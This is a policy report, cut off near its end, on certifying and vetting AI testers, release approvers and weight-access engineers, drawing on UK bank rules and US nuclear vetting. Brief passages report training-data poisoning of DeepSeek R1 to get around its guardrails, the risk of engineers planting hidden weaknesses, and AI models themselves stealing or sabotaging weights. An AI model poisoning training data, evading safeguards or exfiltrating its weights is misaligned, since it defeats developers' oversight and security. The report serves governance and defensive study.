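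Everyone who tests AI agents has to decide how many tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, to allow. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice. The researchers tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five sets of difficult tasks, running each model ten times per task. In half of the runs they told the model whether each answer was right, and in the other half only that its answer had been saved. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run.

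The table shows how much the average score rose when the researchers increased the token limit from the usual level.

| Test | Subject | Usual limit (tokens) | Higher limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks by typed command | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
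| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

A tester who kept to the usual token limit would have underestimated the models by almost 12 points in mathematics and expert knowledge. Those figures are averages, though. The gains varied widely between models, and the mathematics test had only 12 tasks. In medicine, using more than six hundred times as many tokens made hardly any difference. A tester therefore needs to know when a higher limit is worth using.

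The effect on hacking ability is larger. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the length of a hacking task by how long a human expert would need to complete it. It estimates that the strongest models could complete tasks of roughly two hours 80 per cent of the time when they had 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks of 14 hours when they had 50 million. One simulated attack on a network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

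Testers also choose a scaffold, the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and check its work. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on five models, using 139 questions that required browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Each model was meant to try each question three times with each scaffold. On the harder questions, the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 varied by 28 percentage points depending on the scaffold, compared with six for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Opus, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, gained the most from the more elaborate scaffolds on these questions, although Starace had predicted before the experiment that the choice of scaffold would matter less for more capable models.

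The 28-point gap excludes attempts that a software fault may have spoiled. When Starace counted them as wrong answers, the gap halved to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, which may explain part of the gap.

Starace cites an earlier example from Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33 per cent of a set of software tasks with little elicitation and 62.2 per cent with more. Even the format of a question can affect the score. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that a model scored 90 per cent on a test of bias with answer options and could score 99 per cent on the same questions without them.

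Poor testing can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. McFadyen and colleagues gave a model credit if any of its answers was right, even if it later replaced that answer with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most of the tests. On the expert-knowledge questions, answering repeatedly raised the model's score by 25.2 points when it got feedback on whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it did not.

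A tester has to know the hazard to choose between those two conditions. A hacker usually finds out at once whether a break-in has worked, so a hacking test that gives the model feedback is fairly realistic. Someone trying to grow a virus may wait weeks for an ambiguous result. A statistician who knew nothing about laboratory work could easily give the model feedback that no real attacker would get.

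These experiments show that a tester's routine choices can change a finding enough to affect a release. They varied only the method, so they do not measure how much better a skilled tester does than an unskilled one.

### Competence in approvers and engineers

A release approver judges a safety argument, the claims and evidence meant to show that a release will not cause severe harm, and seldom runs the tests herself. Suppose a tester reports that a model could not complete hacking tasks longer than two hours. A competent approver would ask how many tokens the model could use and whether its score was still rising when the test stopped. If it was, the score is only a minimum estimate of the model's ability, as AISI points out, and the argument for release is weaker than it looked.

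An approver also has to be willing to refuse approval, which is partly a matter of character and would fall under "personal characteristics" in the British statute. An employer cannot judge this willingness by counting refusals, because a good approver at a careful company might never need to refuse anything. The employer could instead look at whether she has ever asked for more tests, delayed a launch or put a disagreement with her manager in writing.

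Competence under FIT includes having enough time to do the job, which may be the part AI companies find hardest to provide. An employer should hesitate to certify even a very able approver if she routinely receives a long report the evening before a launch.

For engineers, competence means secure practice. An engineer who controls access to the weights should limit its scope and duration, notice requests that make no sense, and know how an intruder might use a colleague's account. These skills are easier to check than a tester's or approver's judgement, because the company can send her fake requests and see which she grants.

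### What European law asks for

The European Union already has rules on the competence of people who work with AI, but they do not require an employer to vouch for a named person. Article 4 of the EU AI Act originally required organisations that provide or use AI systems to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had enough "AI literacy" to use AI sensibly and understand its risks. A November 2025 proposal would have replaced this duty with encouragement, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*.

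Lawmakers settled on a weaker duty instead. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. Organisations must still take measures to support AI literacy, but AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that they do not have to guarantee that every individual reaches a certain level. A certificate on the British model would require judging whether each individual meets a standard, although it would cover far fewer people.

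Article 26 is more specific. It requires organisations that use "high-risk" AI systems, for instance to choose between job applicants, to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The amendments postponed these duties for stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027. Authority matters for release approvers because someone who understands the danger but cannot stop a launch is of limited use. But the article concerns the use of high-risk systems, so it does not set a standard for the people who test a frontier model before release.

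The closest thing to a standard for testers is in the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, evaluation teams should combine technical expertise with knowledge of the particular risk. According to the summary in Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must also use elicitation that is at least state of the art and that matches what people misusing the model could do.

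Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless they have already shown the model to be comparably safe or cannot find any after reasonable efforts. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), these evaluators need relevant technical expertise, whether academic or professional. METR (2025), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, has published a template safety framework for companies, with separate sections on qualified evaluation teams and adequate resources.

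The Code's standard for a company's own testers applies to the team, whereas a certificate names one person. The team standard seems better for biological weapons, because few people know both virology and how to get a model to perform at its best. A certification scheme could divide the work between people, since British law already requires each certificate to describe the work it covers. One certificate might cover decisions about whether the elicitation was good enough, and another might cover decisions about what the results mean for biological risk.

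### The lack of an agreed body of knowledge

The main objection to assessing competence in this field is that there is no agreement on what a competent person should know. *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, 2023) proposed a new profession to sign off AI systems, but noted a lack of consensus on the methods needed for safe AI.

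Elicitation is a good example of the problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance, and treats how much effort a dangerous capability test needs as an open question. Knowledge also goes out of date quickly. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reached higher scores at large token limits, so a limit adequate for last year's models may be too low for this year's.

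Supporters of certification can reply that banks judge competence for each job, often without an exam. Unless the job requires a qualification, a firm can rely on the person's experience and training for that role, as it normally would when assessing someone who approves trading algorithms.

This reply shows that a law can require employers to judge competence without giving them a syllabus, but not that AI companies would judge it well. Unlike a trader's losses, a tester's worst mistake may stay hidden for months, because an ability the tester missed comes to light only when somebody else finds it. The company would also set the standard its own employee has to meet.

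It may be enough to begin with bad practice, which is easier to agree on. Few people in the field would now defend a tester who reported a single score without stating the token limit, or who never asked whether broken software had caused a failed attempt. Methods are developing too. AISI's *Science of Evaluations* lists a protocol for elicitation experiments, a statistical framework for checking the AI models that mark test answers, and a case study on reading the records of agents' work. An employer could refuse a certificate to anyone unfamiliar with such work, though that would exclude only the clearly unprepared.

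### A tester who misses a capability

Suppose a developer requires extra safeguards for any model that can complete eight-hour hacking tasks. A tester allows 2.5 million tokens per task, finds that the model can complete tasks of up to two hours, and concludes that it does not need the safeguards. After release, another team allows 50 million tokens per task and finds that the model can complete tasks of up to 14 hours. Based on AISI's figures, both results could be correct for the same model.

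The tester has been honest, so the employer has to consider only her competence. It should ask whether a good tester would have used a higher limit at the time, with the same deadline and computing budget. If the employer gave her three days and refused her request for more tokens, the employer is mostly to blame.

AISI had a comparable experience. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, about half the doubling time it had estimated the previous November. It stated the limit of 2.5 million tokens with its results and warned that its method understated what the models could do. A tester who gave the same warning should keep her certificate, even though the finding proved too low. If she had presented two hours as the most the model could ever manage, she would have made an avoidable mistake, and her employer might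 reasonably require training before renewing it.

When an employee has broken the Conduct Rules through lack of competence, the FCA tells firms to consider whether training or experience has since remedied it, whether the breach was part of a pattern, and how likely it is to recur. The same questions would suit a tester who missed a problem through honest error. If testers lost their certificates after any miss, they would have a strong reason to hide their misses, which would add dishonesty to the original error.

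### An applicant with an old finding of research misconduct

Suppose a university found twelve years ago that a doctoral student had invented data for a published paper, and he now applies for a job interpreting the results of tests for dangerous AI capabilities. An employer following FIT would have to consider the finding, since disciplinary proceedings and dishonesty outside finance are both relevant, but it could still hire him. Under the FCA's guidance on past breaches, firms should consider how serious and recent the conduct was, whether the person shows remorse and insight, and how relevant the conduct is to the job.

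The finding's relevance weighs heavily against him, because his colleagues would have to rely on results they could not easily check. In his favour, he may have spent ten years publishing work that other researchers have repeated, and may have disclosed the finding before the employer asked. Concealing it would be fresh dishonesty and probably a better reason to refuse him than the original offence. A finding of careless record-keeping would mainly concern his competence, which later training could improve.

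The employer could hire him to build test tasks, which would not need a certificate under the draft definition, and decide whether to certify him once his colleagues had checked his work for a year or two. An automatic ban would be simpler to run, but it would treat one lapse by a student the same as a career of fraud.

### An approver who gains from release

Suppose a release approver owns £4 million of shares in her company and expects a launch to raise their value by 5 per cent. She stands to gain £200,000 by approving it. She has no debts, so she passes the FCA's test of financial soundness. The examples in FIT concern people who cannot pay what they owe, but the problem here is that she could profit from her own decision.

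*Fitness and Propriety* (2019), a draft guide to the same criteria, has a broader definition, under which a person's financial circumstances must not risk compromising their professional or ethical conduct. A large shareholding could well fall under this definition. But AI companies commonly pay their staff partly in shares, so an employer that applied it strictly might have to find most of its experienced approvers unfit.

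It would be better to treat her shares as a problem with how the company arranged the job. The company could require her to disclose them, and give a vote on the release to someone whose pay does not depend on it. It could also stop her from selling for several years, so that she would share in the loss if the release went badly. British banks defer bonuses in a similar way, under pay rules separate from certification. Delaying her sales would only partly solve the problem in AI, because a release could do great harm to strangers without lowering the share price much.

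The shares would bear on her fitness if she hid them from the people who rely on her approval. The employer could then refuse her a certificate for lack of integrity, even if her finances were sound.

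## Vetting people with access to model weights

An engineer can be fit and proper for her job and still be the wrong person to have access to model weights. Suppose she is skilled, honest and free of debt, but a foreign government has started threatening her parents. She might copy the weights to protect them, yet an employer applying the FIT criteria would probably find nothing against her, because the criteria deal mainly with her own record and abilities.

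Whoever vets an engineer with access to model weights would want to know whether anyone could bribe, threaten or trick her, as well as whether she has done anything wrong. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) quotes a definition of insider risk that covers harm insiders do through their authorised access "wittingly or unwittingly", so it includes an engineer who is tricked into causing harm.

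Vetting matters more for engineers with access to model weights than for testers or release approvers, because nobody can recall a stolen copy of the weights, whereas another team can repeat a test if a tester gets the result wrong. In a 2024 report, the American research organisation RAND warned that stolen weights would give an attacker a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them".

An engineer who can change the weights could also do harm without stealing them, for instance by training a hidden weakness into the model. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *AI Integrity* argues that tampering gets too little attention compared with theft. But vetting staff would not stop outsiders from tampering through the training data. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, which gave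 users a way around the model's safety guardrails.

### Vetting at nuclear sites and pathogen laboratories

The United States has long vetted people in jobs where one person could cause a disaster. Three of its programmes differ a good deal in how often they repeat the checks and who decides.

| | Nuclear weapons sites | Nuclear power plants | Pathogen laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs vetting | Staff who can reach nuclear explosives or the most dangerous nuclear material | Staff who enter protected areas alone or could affect safety electronically | Staff with access to listed pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax |
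| How often | Every 12 months | Supervisor's review every year; criminal and credit checks every three or five years | Government check at least every three years |
| Who decides | A federal official | The plant's operator | The federal government, and also the laboratory for the most dangerous pathogens |
| Appeal | Hearing before an administrative judge, then review by a senior official | Internal review by managers | Written appeal to the government |

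The Department of Energy, which is responsible for building and maintaining American nuclear weapons, runs the strictest of the three, the Human Reliability Program. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program* requires staff to have a high-level security clearance before they join. Each year a supervisor reviews their behaviour, a doctor examines them, a psychologist interviews them and a security specialist goes through their file. They take a psychological test every third year, and at least one random drug test and one random alcohol test every 12 months. Some also face a counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a lie detector test.

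Supervisors must report a long list of warning signs, from deceit and recurring financial irresponsibility to moodiness. Staff must report such signs in themselves and in certified colleagues. Anyone who takes five consecutive days of sick leave must see one of the programme's doctors or psychologists before returning to normal duties.

Officials must resolve any doubt about a person against that person. They can remove someone from sensitive work at once as a precaution, but the removal is not in itself a reason to stop their pay. A person who loses certification has 20 working days to ask for reconsideration or a hearing. At the hearing, they can bring a lawyer and call witnesses, but they must show that the decision was clearly wrong or that the circumstances are extraordinary. Evidence that they have reformed since the decision does not count.

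AI developers could also copy the programme's rule that makes vetting a fallback. Before managers nominate another job for the programme, they must analyse whether tighter physical or administrative controls would remove the need to include it. If so, they must use those controls where practicable.

The operator of a nuclear power plant decides who gets access. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* covers people who could harm a plant's safety or security electronically, even from a remote location. An engineer who works from home on the computers that store model weights is in a similar position.

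The operator must confirm the person's identity, ask about their last three years of employment, and review their criminal record and full credit history. It must also speak to referees outside the family and arrange a psychological assessment. The operator repeats the criminal and credit checks every three years for the plant's network administrators and the people who decide on others' access, and every five years for most staff.

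At least every 31 days, a manager must approve the list of people allowed into a plant's most sensitive areas, which may include only those who still need access. People who are refused access can learn the reasons, provide more information and get an impartial internal review, but they cannot enter in the meantime. Another plant cannot let them in, even under escort, until it has vetted them again.

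This arrangement resembles bank certification, since the employer makes the judgement under public rules. But the operator has much less freedom than a bank over what to check, and must have the whole programme audited about every two years. The appeal process is also weaker than the one at weapons sites, because the operator reviews its own decision.

Anyone who needs access to pathogens on the federal list must pass an FBI check for facts that disqualify them by law, such as a serious criminal conviction or illegal drug use. These tests are fairly crude, and a researcher who had become dangerously resentful could pass them all. Since 2012, federal rules have therefore also required laboratories to assess the suitability of people who work with the most dangerous pathogens, before they get access and while they have it.

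### What RAND and the EU ask of AI developers

RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, described about 40 ways to attack a developer. RAND said companies could take some steps right away, such as giving fewer people access to the weights, setting up insider threat programmes and hiring outsiders to simulate attacks. Limiting access reduces the need for vetting, because a company does not have to worry about the loyalty of someone who cannot reach the weights.

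A later report, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, applies the same approach to the ideas behind the models, such as better training methods. It sets out five security levels matched to increasingly capable attackers. It mainly recommends dividing information into compartments, so that staff see only what their work requires. The higher levels add more intensive personnel checks.

A company can keep model weights on a few secured servers, but RAND points out that insights exist in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. Limits on access therefore protect weights much better than they protect know-how. To protect its training methods, a company has to depend more on the people who know them.

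The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for background checks on signatories' employees and contractors who have, or could reasonably get, access to the weights of unreleased models or to the systems that control that access. It also treats theft or sabotage by the models themselves as an insider threat, which background checks can't address. The code lets each company decide what the checks cover, whereas American plant operators have to follow a detailed list.

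Developers have made commitments in this area for several years. OpenAI said in October 2023 that it was investing in "insider threat safeguards" for unreleased weights, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts frontier developers' current security at about level three of RAND's five security levels. That level is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders, but not a hostile state. An engineer working for a foreign intelligence service would be both an insider and part of a state operation, so it is doubtful that this level would stop her.

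The same article describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group gained access to the company's Mythos Preview model through an outside contractor's access. The article describes access to the model, not to its weights. The case still shows why vetting should cover contractors as well as employees, as the nuclear rules do.

### Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole confidential information about the chips and software that Google uses to train AI models. A jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

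The trade-secret convictions stood, and Ding was sentenced to one year minus a day in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

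The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) gives the prosecution's account of how he did it. Google hired Ding in 2019 and gave him access to the information for his work. In May 2022 he began copying material into the notes application on his company laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them to a personal account. He uploaded more than 1,000 files over the next year. Within a month of the first upload, he was receiving e-mails about a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, at about $14,800 a month. He later founded his own Chinese company, and he told Google about neither the job nor the company.

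Pre-employment vetting would probably have missed him, since the thefts began three years after he was hired. The Wire China reported that he had previously worked at two leading American chip-design firms, so his employment history would have looked reassuring.

A yearly review would have had a somewhat better chance of catching Ding. At least one would have fallen in the 19 months between the first upload and the day Google discovered it, and by then he had outside work to hide. But he might have lied. In December 2023 Google noticed some newer uploads and questioned him. According to the indictment, he said he had no intention of leaving and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, then booked a one-way ticket to Beijing six days later.

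While Ding was in China, a colleague had also been scanning his badge at the office, at his request, to make it look as though he was there. At a nuclear plant, this colleague would have had yearly training in spotting suspicious behaviour and a duty to report it. The colleague might then have refused, or at least wondered why Ding was asking.

The best evidence was in Google's own records. When the company learned that Ding had presented himself to investors as the head of a Chinese firm, it searched his network activity and found the earlier uploads. The judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet it went unnoticed for more than a year and a half. Routine checks of transfers made by staff with sensitive access would have had a good chance of finding it sooner.

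### Bruce Ivins

In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States and infected 17 others. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins had sent them. He was a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for many years at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. He died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case against him. A committee of the National Research Council reported in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax had come from.

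The vetting of Ivins failed, whether or not he was guilty. He held a security clearance, but a panel of experts that reviewed his psychiatric records after his death found a long history of serious problems that should have kept him from getting one. The panel thought the Army could have discovered much of this by following up on information available to it. Ivins also kept working with anthrax for years after the attacks, while the government was tightening its checks.

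The panel knew what the FBI believed Ivins had done, which makes earlier signs look clearer than they could have at the time. Many people with a history of mental illness never hurt anyone. Still, both his case and Ding's suggest that an organisation may gain more from having somebody read the information it already holds than from adding another check.

### How many innocent people a check would flag

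Malicious insiders are rare, so even an accurate check will flag mostly innocent people. Suppose 500 employees have access to a model's weights and one of them plans to steal them. The company uses a check that catches 90 per cent of malicious insiders and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else, or about 25 people. These figures are invented, and they probably make the check look better than a real one would be.

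On average, the check would flag 0.9 insiders (90 per cent of one) and about 25 innocent people (5 per cent of 499). The chance that a flagged person is the insider is therefore 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 25), or about 3.5 per cent (roughly one in 29).

A company that dismissed everyone the check flagged would lose about 25 loyal employees and still have a 10 per cent chance of keeping the thief. It would do better to investigate flagged employees further. If it gave them a second, independent check of the same accuracy, only one or two loyal employees would fail both. But the chance of catching the thief would fall from 90 to 81 per cent, because the second check could miss her even if the first had flagged her.

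Repeating the check every year adds to the problem. If its mistakes were random, a loyal employee would have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false flag in ten years. In practice the check would probably flag the same people repeatedly, such as those with unusual finances or relatives abroad, which would concentrate the harm on fewer employees.

Cutting access can work as well as vetting, without accusing anyone. If the company cut the number of people with access from 500 to 50 without knowing who the insider was, she would lose her access nine times out of ten, which is as often as the check would catch her. Vetting the remaining 50 would then wrongly flag only two or three people, and the chance that the insider both kept her access and passed the check would be about one in a hundred. A real insider might work hard to be among the 50, so the true chance could be higher. It would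 still be better to cut access first and then vet the people who are left.

### Privacy and dissent

Vetting on the nuclear model would seriously intrude on an engineer's life. Staff in the Human Reliability Program must report any physical or mental condition that requires medication or treatment. An engineer with depression might avoid seeing a doctor to protect her job, which would make her less reliable and leave her employer knowing less about her health.

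The programme has some safeguards against this. One of its stated aims is early treatment and rehabilitation, and it keeps psychological records separate and lets only a few medical staff see them. At power plants, a background check requires the person's signed consent, and the person can correct mistakes in the findings. Consent means less, however, when refusing it means losing the job. British and European law also restricts employers' use of health data, so an AI developer there could not adopt the American medical checks unchanged. For most engineers, checks of identity, past employment and outside interests seem proportionate, but a yearly psychological interview seems excessive.

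Vetting could also become a way to get rid of critics. The programme's warning signs include hostility towards authority and failure to follow work directives. An AI company could easily describe an engineer who objects to a launch in those terms. An internal review like the one at power plants would protect her poorly, because the managers she had criticised might choose the reviewers. An AI scheme would need an appeal to someone outside the company and a rule that raising a safety concern can never count against a person.

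### Foreign staff

AI developers recruit worldwide, and a vetting scheme could shut out many of their best people. The clearance that the Human Reliability Program requires is normally open only to US citizens. Supporters of such limits can point out that some governments pressure their citizens abroad, especially those with family at home, and that Ding is a Chinese national who took Google's secrets to Chinese companies.

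But nationality is a weak predictor of theft. Nearly all foreign engineers are loyal, so excluding them would wrongly flag far more people than the check in the example. Ivins was American, and even in Ding's case, the judge did not find enough evidence that he meant to help the Chinese state. Much of what prosecutors described looks like an attempt to get rich.

A scheme can vet foreigners without banning them, as American power plants do. An operator has to verify a foreign applicant's immigration status and document its attempts to get a credit history from the other country. Some foreign records will be impossible to get or to trust, and this gap also affects citizens who have lived abroad. It would be fairer to ask everyone about specific pressures, such as debts, threats and payments from foreign organisations, and to give people a safe way to tell their employer about an approach or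 a threat to their family without losing their careers.

### What a certificate could do

A certificate could cover what an employer can find out for itself. In the earlier example of a developer with 2,000 staff, ten people held certificates because they either decided who could access the weights or changed the controls. Their employer could make each certificate depend on whether the holder had disclosed outside work and still needed their powers, and whether anyone had looked into concerns raised by colleagues. It could also have someone review the access the holder had approved. Some of these checks should happen more than once a year, since a certificate issued in March would still be valid if a rival offered the holder money in June. The monthly approval of access lists at nuclear plants is a better model for deciding who still needs access.

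The employer has little chance of finding out whether a foreign intelligence service has recruited one of the ten. Only the state has the information to check that, and in Britain a private company generally needs a government sponsor before its staff can get a security clearance. Vetting ten people per developer would be a small job for the government. It would also let the government effectively remove someone from a private company for reasons it might not disclose, so the person would need a right of appeal.

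For the other 140 people who could reach the weights, limits on access would help more than a certificate or a clearance. A rule for American nuclear facilities, reproduced by FindLaw, requires operators to identify every job in which someone could steal nuclear material or commit dangerous sabotage, whether alone, with an unvetted accomplice, or by ordering or coercing someone else to help. An AI developer could list the jobs that pose a similar risk to its weights and redesign them until nobody could copy the weights alone. These limits would also work for AI agents. They would have done less to protect what Ding took, because engineers have to know how a system works to build it.

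## What the annual assessment would require

A bank bases its yearly assessment mostly on information it already holds, such as appraisals and complaints. An AI developer could do the same with the test reports, access logs and release meeting minutes it keeps for other reasons.

### The yearly cycle in a bank

The PRA has no set expectation about the form or procedure banks use to assess people, according to *Key update on SM&CR reforms*, a summary by the law firm HFW. A bank must still record that it is satisfied that the person is fit and proper, and must make one senior manager accountable for the process.

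*Fitness and Propriety Definitions, Sources of Information and Assessment Record Template* (2017), the Banking Standards Board's voluntary guidance for its member firms, lists in more detail the evidence a firm might use. For a yearly renewal, most firms rely heavily on the staff appraisal, with its ratings and comments from colleagues. Employees also declare, for example, that they face no criminal investigation and can repay their loans. Each firm decides how often to repeat outside checks, such as criminal and credit checks, and may repeat them less than once a year.

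The declarations also test honesty. A firm may still certify someone who admits to being in debt and has a plan to deal with it. If she hides the debt and it comes out later, hiding it may itself cast doubt on her integrity.

*Fitness and Propriety*, the board's companion guide, distinguishes positive evidence of fitness from a lack of bad news. A firm judging someone's honesty often has only the lack of bad news to go on.

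Banks choose their own assessors. The Banking Standards Board's record form has space for the names of several assessors, their reasons and any gaps in the evidence. The assessors can find the person fit, fit subject to limits such as closer supervision, or unfit.

A firm can also narrow the work a certificate covers, or issue it for only three months so that it has to reassess the person then. Someone who missed compulsory training because of illness would normally just need a new date and extra supervision until then. But *Fitness and Propriety* lists deliberate dishonesty and serious misconduct as problems that a firm may be unable to put right. The same can apply if someone agrees to training and then fails to attend.

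In April 2026 the FCA issued guidance that made the annual cycle lighter, partly by letting firms certify people by e-mail or in an appraisal. The firm should give the employee a certificate that shows the dates it is valid. The FCA expects a renewal to be less detailed than a first assessment, because firms should deal with major changes when they happen. Most respondents welcomed this, according to the FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026), though some said the regime still imposed significant costs.

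Section 63F requires a firm that refuses a certificate to give written notice. *Fitness and Propriety* recommends that the firm also offer an appeal, heard by someone with suitable authority and skill who took no part in the original decision. If the person being assessed leaves before the assessment is finished, the firm should record that it is incomplete, since a future employer may ask.

### Changes of role and emergency cover

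Under the April guidance, the FCA expects a bank to assess a certified employee before she starts a new certified function that requires different knowledge, training, qualifications or personal characteristics, even if her yearly renewal is not yet due. A large enough change within the same function may also require a new assessment, after which the firm reissues the certificate or withdraws it.

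A tester's work can change substantially without a change of job title, for instance when the company first connects its model to laboratory equipment. An AI scheme should therefore treat responsibility for a new hazard as a change of role.

The four-week exception for emergency cover applies only if the firm could not reasonably have foreseen the absence, so it covers sudden illness but not planned parental leave. The exception does not apply to work that requires a qualification, and the replacement needs a certificate before starting that work.

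Under this four-week rule, if a release approver at an AI developer fell ill two days before a launch, an uncertified colleague could make the most important decision of the month. The company would do better to certify deputies in advance. The FCA already allows a certificate to cover work the person is not currently doing, if the firm has assessed them for it.

For the other two jobs, limited cover could be enough. A stand-in without a certificate could cut off access to model weights but not grant it, or keep tests running but leave the findings to a certified tester.

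### References from past employers

Before first certifying someone, a bank must take reasonable steps to get a reference from their current employer and from everyone who employed them in the past six years. The FCA's *SYSC 22 Regulatory references* also requires a reference at each renewal, but the one already on file will usually do. Since April 2026 the FCA has expected past employers to reply within four weeks, down from six. It shortened the deadline because slow references were delaying recruitment, and kept the deadline as guidance rather than a rule to allow for complicated cases.

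Financial firms use a standard reference form, on which the past employer must state which certified jobs the person held, whether it found them unfit, and whether it disciplined them for unfitness or for breaking the Conduct Rules. It must also disclose anything else it reasonably considers relevant to their fitness. The answers generally cover six years, but serious misconduct has no time limit. However, the FCA accepts that a small, isolated act of dishonesty many years ago may not be serious enough to mention.

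For six years after the person leaves, a firm must correct its reference if it later learns something important. It must not sign any agreement that limits what it can disclose, even to settle a dispute with a departing employee.

People who resign during an investigation are harder to deal with. The FCA says firms should finish investigations before the person leaves where feasible, but does not oblige them to investigate every allegation. A firm does not necessarily have to mention unfinished disciplinary proceedings. Since April 2026, however, it should consider disclosing suspected misconduct if it has good grounds for believing the allegation and the matter would be important if true. Disclosure must also be fair and lawful, and the employee should normally have had a chance to answer the allegation.

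The investigation need not be complete. A firm may be satisfied that misconduct took place before it knows how much harm was done. The FCA added this guidance after hearing that the form might not bring out adverse information. Some respondents worried about unproven allegations and fairness to the employee.

In an AI version, many references would be uninformative at first, because many applicants would come from universities or from companies abroad. Banks already have to request references from employers outside the regime, but the FCA accepts that these employers may not be willing to say enough, and that foreign law may prevent some from answering. The ban on agreements to keep quiet would be useful from the start, since it would bind every developer the law covered. The scheme's protection for people who raise safety concerns should extend to references, so that a company could not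 use one to punish a critic.

### Evidence for the three AI jobs

The table lists what an employer could put in each file. The engineer here controls access to model weights, as in the draft definition.

| Evidence | Tester | Engineer controlling weight access | Release approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of work | Findings that a second team has checked by repeating the tests | Requests granted and refused, with reasons | Every vote, with reasons written at the time |
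| Automatic records | Logs of all test attempts, including any left out of the report | Logs of permissions, expiry dates and changes to controls | Times at which she received and opened each report |
| Practical exercise | A model with a planted ability for her to find | Fake requests for access | A safety argument with a planted flaw |
| Views of others | The second team and people who relied on her findings | Security staff and people who asked for access | Colleagues on the release committee, including recorded dissents |
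| Training | Current elicitation methods and the hazard she tests for | Secure practice and signs of a hijacked account | How to read test results and judge their limits |

All three would also declare outside work, shares in the company and any attempt to bribe or threaten them.

The assessor should choose which findings to check, because a tester could otherwise offer only her best work. Repeating tests is expensive, so the second team might check three findings out of ten, chosen at random. If the tester had falsified one of the ten, the team would have a 30 per cent chance of checking it. For the other seven, the assessor could quickly compare the number of attempts in the logs with the number in the report.

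An engineer's clean access log shows only that no problems were recorded. His responses to the fake requests can provide positive evidence of his competence, though not of his honesty.

To assess someone who approves releases, the employer needs the reasons she gave before anyone knew how the release would turn out, because reasons written afterwards would probably be more flattering. The file should also include her dissents, and the employer should not count them as poor teamwork.

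The choice of assessor matters because a line manager knows the person best but may want the launch to go ahead. The head of another testing team could judge a tester's technical work, together with someone from security or personnel whose bonus doesn't depend on the release. Small developers may have to use an outside assessor.

### A limited certificate for a tester

In one hypothetical case, a tester settled twelve findings during the year, nine on hacking and three on biology. She trained as a software engineer, but her manager gave her the biology work in May, when the company's virologist left, and nobody reassessed her.

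The second team checked four findings. Its results for three hacking tests matched hers closely. In the biology test, the model had scored 58 per cent, but she had told it after each answer whether it was right. Without this feedback, which someone growing a virus would seldom get so quickly, it scored 41 per cent.

The tester stated in her report that the model received feedback, and the logs matched her account, so the assessors have no reason to doubt her honesty. Her mistake made the model look more dangerous than it was and delayed a launch, but they should treat it as they would one that made a model look safer than it was. If they punished only the errors that cost money, testers would learn to favour release.

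The employer certifies her for hacking, but not for biology, for 12 months. She may work on biology tests under a qualified colleague, and the employer will reassess her after four months. Much of the fault lies with the employer, which should have assessed her in May. *Fitness and Propriety* tells firms to consider whether wider problems in the organisation contributed to an individual's failing. Here the employer also needs to replace its virologist.

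### A renewed certificate for a release approver

A release approver voted for all five launches in the year being assessed. Within a week of the fourth, users found a way around one of the model's safeguards, and the company had to withdraw a feature.

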